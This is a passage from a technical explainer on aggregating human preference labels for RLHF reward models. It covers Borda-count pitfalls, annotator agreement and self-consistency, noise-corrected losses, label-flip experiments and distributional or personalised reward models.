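| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators like A best. The fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do. This happens because the data include response C, which everyone ranks below B. Without C, A would win. A developer can therefore change which good response wins by adding poor ones to the comparisons.

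The majority could also make A win by falsely ranking B last, which would change the averages to 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known about this incentive to misreport under Borda count.

Borda counting also does not account for how much people care. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on university admission in the US. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from poor families. If this information lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of students and raises it by 20 points for the rest, average utility rises by 3.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons favour answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

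Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average utility from comparisons pooled from many people, even with unlimited data. They add that ignoring how strongly people feel is sometimes an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Pooling feedback handles random error well, but lasting differences between people cause problems. If annotators share the same preferences and misjudge every response by a random amount from the same well-behaved distribution, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility.

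### How often annotators agree

HH-RLHF, a well-known early dataset for this kind of training, contains judgments of how helpful and how harmless responses are. Anthropic released it in 2022, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants judge pairs from the dataset again, and they agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

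Other recent datasets have higher agreement. In *TaP* (2025), annotators who could also declare a tie agreed on close to 80% of 300 randomly chosen comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more. However, *HelpSteer3-Preference* calculated this figure after removing outlying answers and the samples with the most disagreement, so it is a poor guide to how often people would agree on a newly collected pair.

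Removing those samples also removes information about what people want. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that when annotators disagreed, they often wanted different lengths or formats, had different tastes, or differed on when a chatbot should refuse a request. Without either being wrong, one annotator may want two sentences and another a detailed list.

Language models used as judges produce fewer conflicts. In *TaP*, they agreed with one another more than 90% of the time and with human annotators up to 90% of the time. But judges can agree because they share a bias. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to compare chatbot responses to their own questions, where one response in each pair used personal information about them. A language model with access to the same information predicted their strong preferences only 59.6% of the time, and the automatic judges favoured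 the personalised responses much more often than the users did.

### How often annotators agree with themselves

The same study shows how much a person's own answers vary. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons in which they had preferred one response. They preferred the same response again in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The other 32% includes both reversals and switches to "about the same". These figures are rough because only ten people took part.

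*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which contain scores of up to 100 instead of choices between pairs. When the same annotator rated two nearly identical items in PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. One annotator rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

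The researchers classified 44 cases in which an annotator had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged 25 to be "non-attitudes", meaning that the annotator had no real opinion but had to give a score. Another 14 were preferences the annotator had apparently formed on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. All 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general.

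Asking annotators to explain their choices may not reveal which answers are unreliable. In Wu's experiment, participants chose between two responses and then had to justify their choice. In 200 trials, the next page secretly showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and many praised the rejected response. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of a firm preference. The result doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because participants could no longer see both responses and had to rely on memory.

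### Separating error from disagreement

A developer should filter out or average away annotators' errors, but lasting disagreement is information about people and may justify giving them different responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two responses can't distinguish error from lasting disagreement. The table shows three situations in which half the annotators pick A and half pick B.

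| Situation | Different annotators disagree | An annotator contradicts their own earlier answer | Annotators decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers erratically | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The developer should collect better answers in the first situation, personalise the responses in the second, and ask a different question in the third. An ordinary dataset contains only the information in the first numerical column, which is the same in all three.

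Two additions to the survey solve the problem. The first is to have some annotators repeat some questions, so that the developer can compare how often two different people disagree with how often one person contradicts themselves. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between these rates is half the variance of people's average answers, when A is coded as +1 and B as −1. For example, if different people disagree 40% of the time and individuals contradict themselves 18% of the time, lasting differences between people account for 22 of the 40 percentage points. The second addition is a "no preference" button, which lets the developer count the people who have no view.

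The calculation assumes that only a stable preference links a person's two answers. Annotators who remember their first answer and repeat it will make lasting disagreement look larger than it is. A person who misunderstands the instructions the same way both times will look like someone with an unusual preference. Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that every lasting difference reflects a difference in values.

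They tested the idea on simulated data with 512 ordinary answers per question and up to 64 of each additional kind. With ordinary answers alone, the software chose among the three treatments about as well as guessing, but with the combined data it reliably chose the right one. Their formula requires far more data to guarantee 95% certainty of the right treatment for one question in the test: about 9,000 repeated pairs of answers and 36,000 ordinary ones. Real datasets often have only one or a few answers per question, so a developer would have to estimate these rates across many questions.

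Filtering out whole annotators is simpler but riskier. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is biased in one direction and that standard noise models can't handle it well.

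Another possible explanation is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour strict annotators over equally careful lenient ones. Demographic and political characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, which is some reassurance that the filter doesn't exclude a particular group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads to better reward models.

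### Losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer can also keep all the labels and change the loss. Label smoothing treats every label as possibly wrong. With an assumed error rate *ε*, it replaces the ordinary loss with

(1 − *ε*) L(label) + *ε* L(opposite label).

This stops the reward model from becoming too confident. With *ε* = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the preferred response a probability of 90%, even if every annotator chose that response.

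Another method tries to undo the errors. If a known fraction *ε* of the labels are the wrong way round, it uses

[(1 − *ε*) L(label) − *ε* L(opposite label)] / (1 − 2*ε*).

To see why this works, consider a comparison whose correct label is A. The recorded label is A with probability 1 − *ε* and B with probability *ε*. In the average of the corrected loss, the terms with L(B) cancel, and L(A) has the coefficient

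[(1 − *ε*)² − *ε*²] / (1 − 2*ε*) = 1.

On average, the corrected loss on noisy labels therefore equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. The two methods have opposite effects, as the table shows for a pair where 80% of the recorded labels favour A.

| Loss | Probability learned for A, with *ε* = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic loss | 80% |
| Label smoothing | 74% |
| Corrected loss | 87.5% |

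The 87.5% estimate is correct if 10% of the labels are wrong. But if the 20% who chose B meant it, the corrected loss shrinks this minority to 12.5% by treating some of their choices as errors. The correction also assumes the same error rate for every pair, although people make more mistakes on close pairs.

When each pair has only one label, a network that can memorise individual pairs will keep lowering the corrected loss by pushing the two scores in each pair further apart, because the subtracted term grows without limit. To prevent this, the developer has to restrict the scores or stop training early.

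Neither method changes the Borda ranking, because each applies a single linear formula to every vote share. In the example with 60% and 40% groups, B would still beat A.

### What happens when labels are wrong

Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. For a network with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed. For one with 2 billion parameters, it halved at about 33%. But accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, hardly changed at first. For the smaller network, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and was still above 61% with 30% reversed.

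The logistic formula explains most of this. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A to B, which gives a score difference of 2.20. Reversing one sixth of the labels at random lowers the recorded share to 77% and the difference to 1.19, but A still ranks first. The smaller difference does no harm by itself, but it leaves less room for other errors. When Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the benefit shrank as the share of reversed labels rose. It disappeared at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Even then, the reward model's own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like an improvement.

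Wu also tested targeted reversals of 30% of the labels. Reversing the closest pairs made the reward model nearly useless, while reversing the clearest ones did little harm. People make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but Wu's test was harsher than random human error. Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, so the labels on close pairs were consistently wrong, whereas random error would leave them right at least half the time.

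*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) used this more realistic kind of noise. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the annotators and scored pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 comparisons. The researchers drew noisy labels from the logistic model, and 33.6% of these differed from the correct ones. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to select the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts.

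The quality of the selected responses, as judged by the large model, rose roughly in line with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. With correct labels, this curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, depending on the size of the reward model. With noisy labels, it explained 95% for the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and 96% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The curve rises so slowly that half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes within about the first 10,300.

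These percentages show that noise barely changed the shape of the curve, but not how much it reduced quality. Aouad and colleagues prove the same upper limit on the improvement with and without noise, but the improvement they can guarantee depends on the amount of noise. The test also suited the method, because the errors were independent and followed the formula that the reward models assumed. The study shows that training can tolerate a great deal of random error, but it does not test disagreement between people, because all the labels came from a single judge with one set of preferences.

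### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the network predicts an average score *μ* and a standard deviation *s*, and the probability that an annotator prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*sₓ*² + *sᵧ*²)).

This is Thurstone's model with a separate amount of variation for each response. A large *s* means some annotators like the response much more than others do.

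They tested the idea in 2023 on the HH-RLHF dataset, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The training data didn't indicate which task each label came from. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the network was trained only on helpfulness labels, 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness labels, and 53% when it was trained on both, so the method detected the hidden difference in what annotators were judging.

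The researchers then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful response higher for 25% of these prompts. A version that outputs a full distribution of scores did so for 32% when it ranked responses by their average score, but for only 13% when it ranked them by their 1st percentile, which penalises disputed responses. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

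This caution penalizes any response that divides opinion, including one that a minority badly needs. The spread also can't reveal whether annotators disagreed or made mistakes, because the network learns it from anonymous choices.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward functions instead of one. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, about 70% of the functions should rank A higher. The method doesn't require data on which group each annotator belongs to, but it needs at least two judgments of each pair, and many public datasets have only one. It also reproduces mistakes along with preferences, since a 30% minority counts the same whether its members disagreed or weren't paying attention.

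Training a separate reward model for each group or person avoids the averaging. In the example with 60% and 40% groups, one group would get A and the other B, each its favourite. Group models require the developer to know who belongs to which group and to assume that people within a group want much the same thing. A model for each person doesn't require groups, but most annotators give too few answers to train one.

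Another option is to train one reward model for everyone and give it information about the person as input. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does this with personal details from users' past chats and their descriptions of recent events. Its model correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people whose answers it had not trained on. Existing reward models given the same personal information averaged 58.8%. Part of the advantage probably comes from training on judgments collected in the same study, and the test covered only 291 comparisons.

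The repeated answers give a rough estimate of the best accuracy a model could reach. If people reproduce a strong preference 74% of the time and their errors are independent, each answer has about a 15% chance of being wrong. Even a perfect model of their stable preferences would then predict only about 85% of their answers.

Some methods learn how likely people are to prefer each response to each other one, instead of giving each response a single score. This allows the preferences to form a cycle. The methods then look for a policy (a rule for choosing responses) that people prefer to any rival policy at least half the time. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three responses so that a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The policy then gives each response a third of the time. Always giving the same response would lose to one of the others by two to one.

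With the 60% and 40% groups, the policy always gives A, which wins 60% of the vote against either B or C, and adding or removing C doesn't change this. But the policy still ignores how strongly people feel, and it gives 40% of people the response they like least. Borda counting chooses B, which everyone ranks first or second. Choosing between A and B requires a judgment about how to treat a minority, which cleaner labels would not provide.
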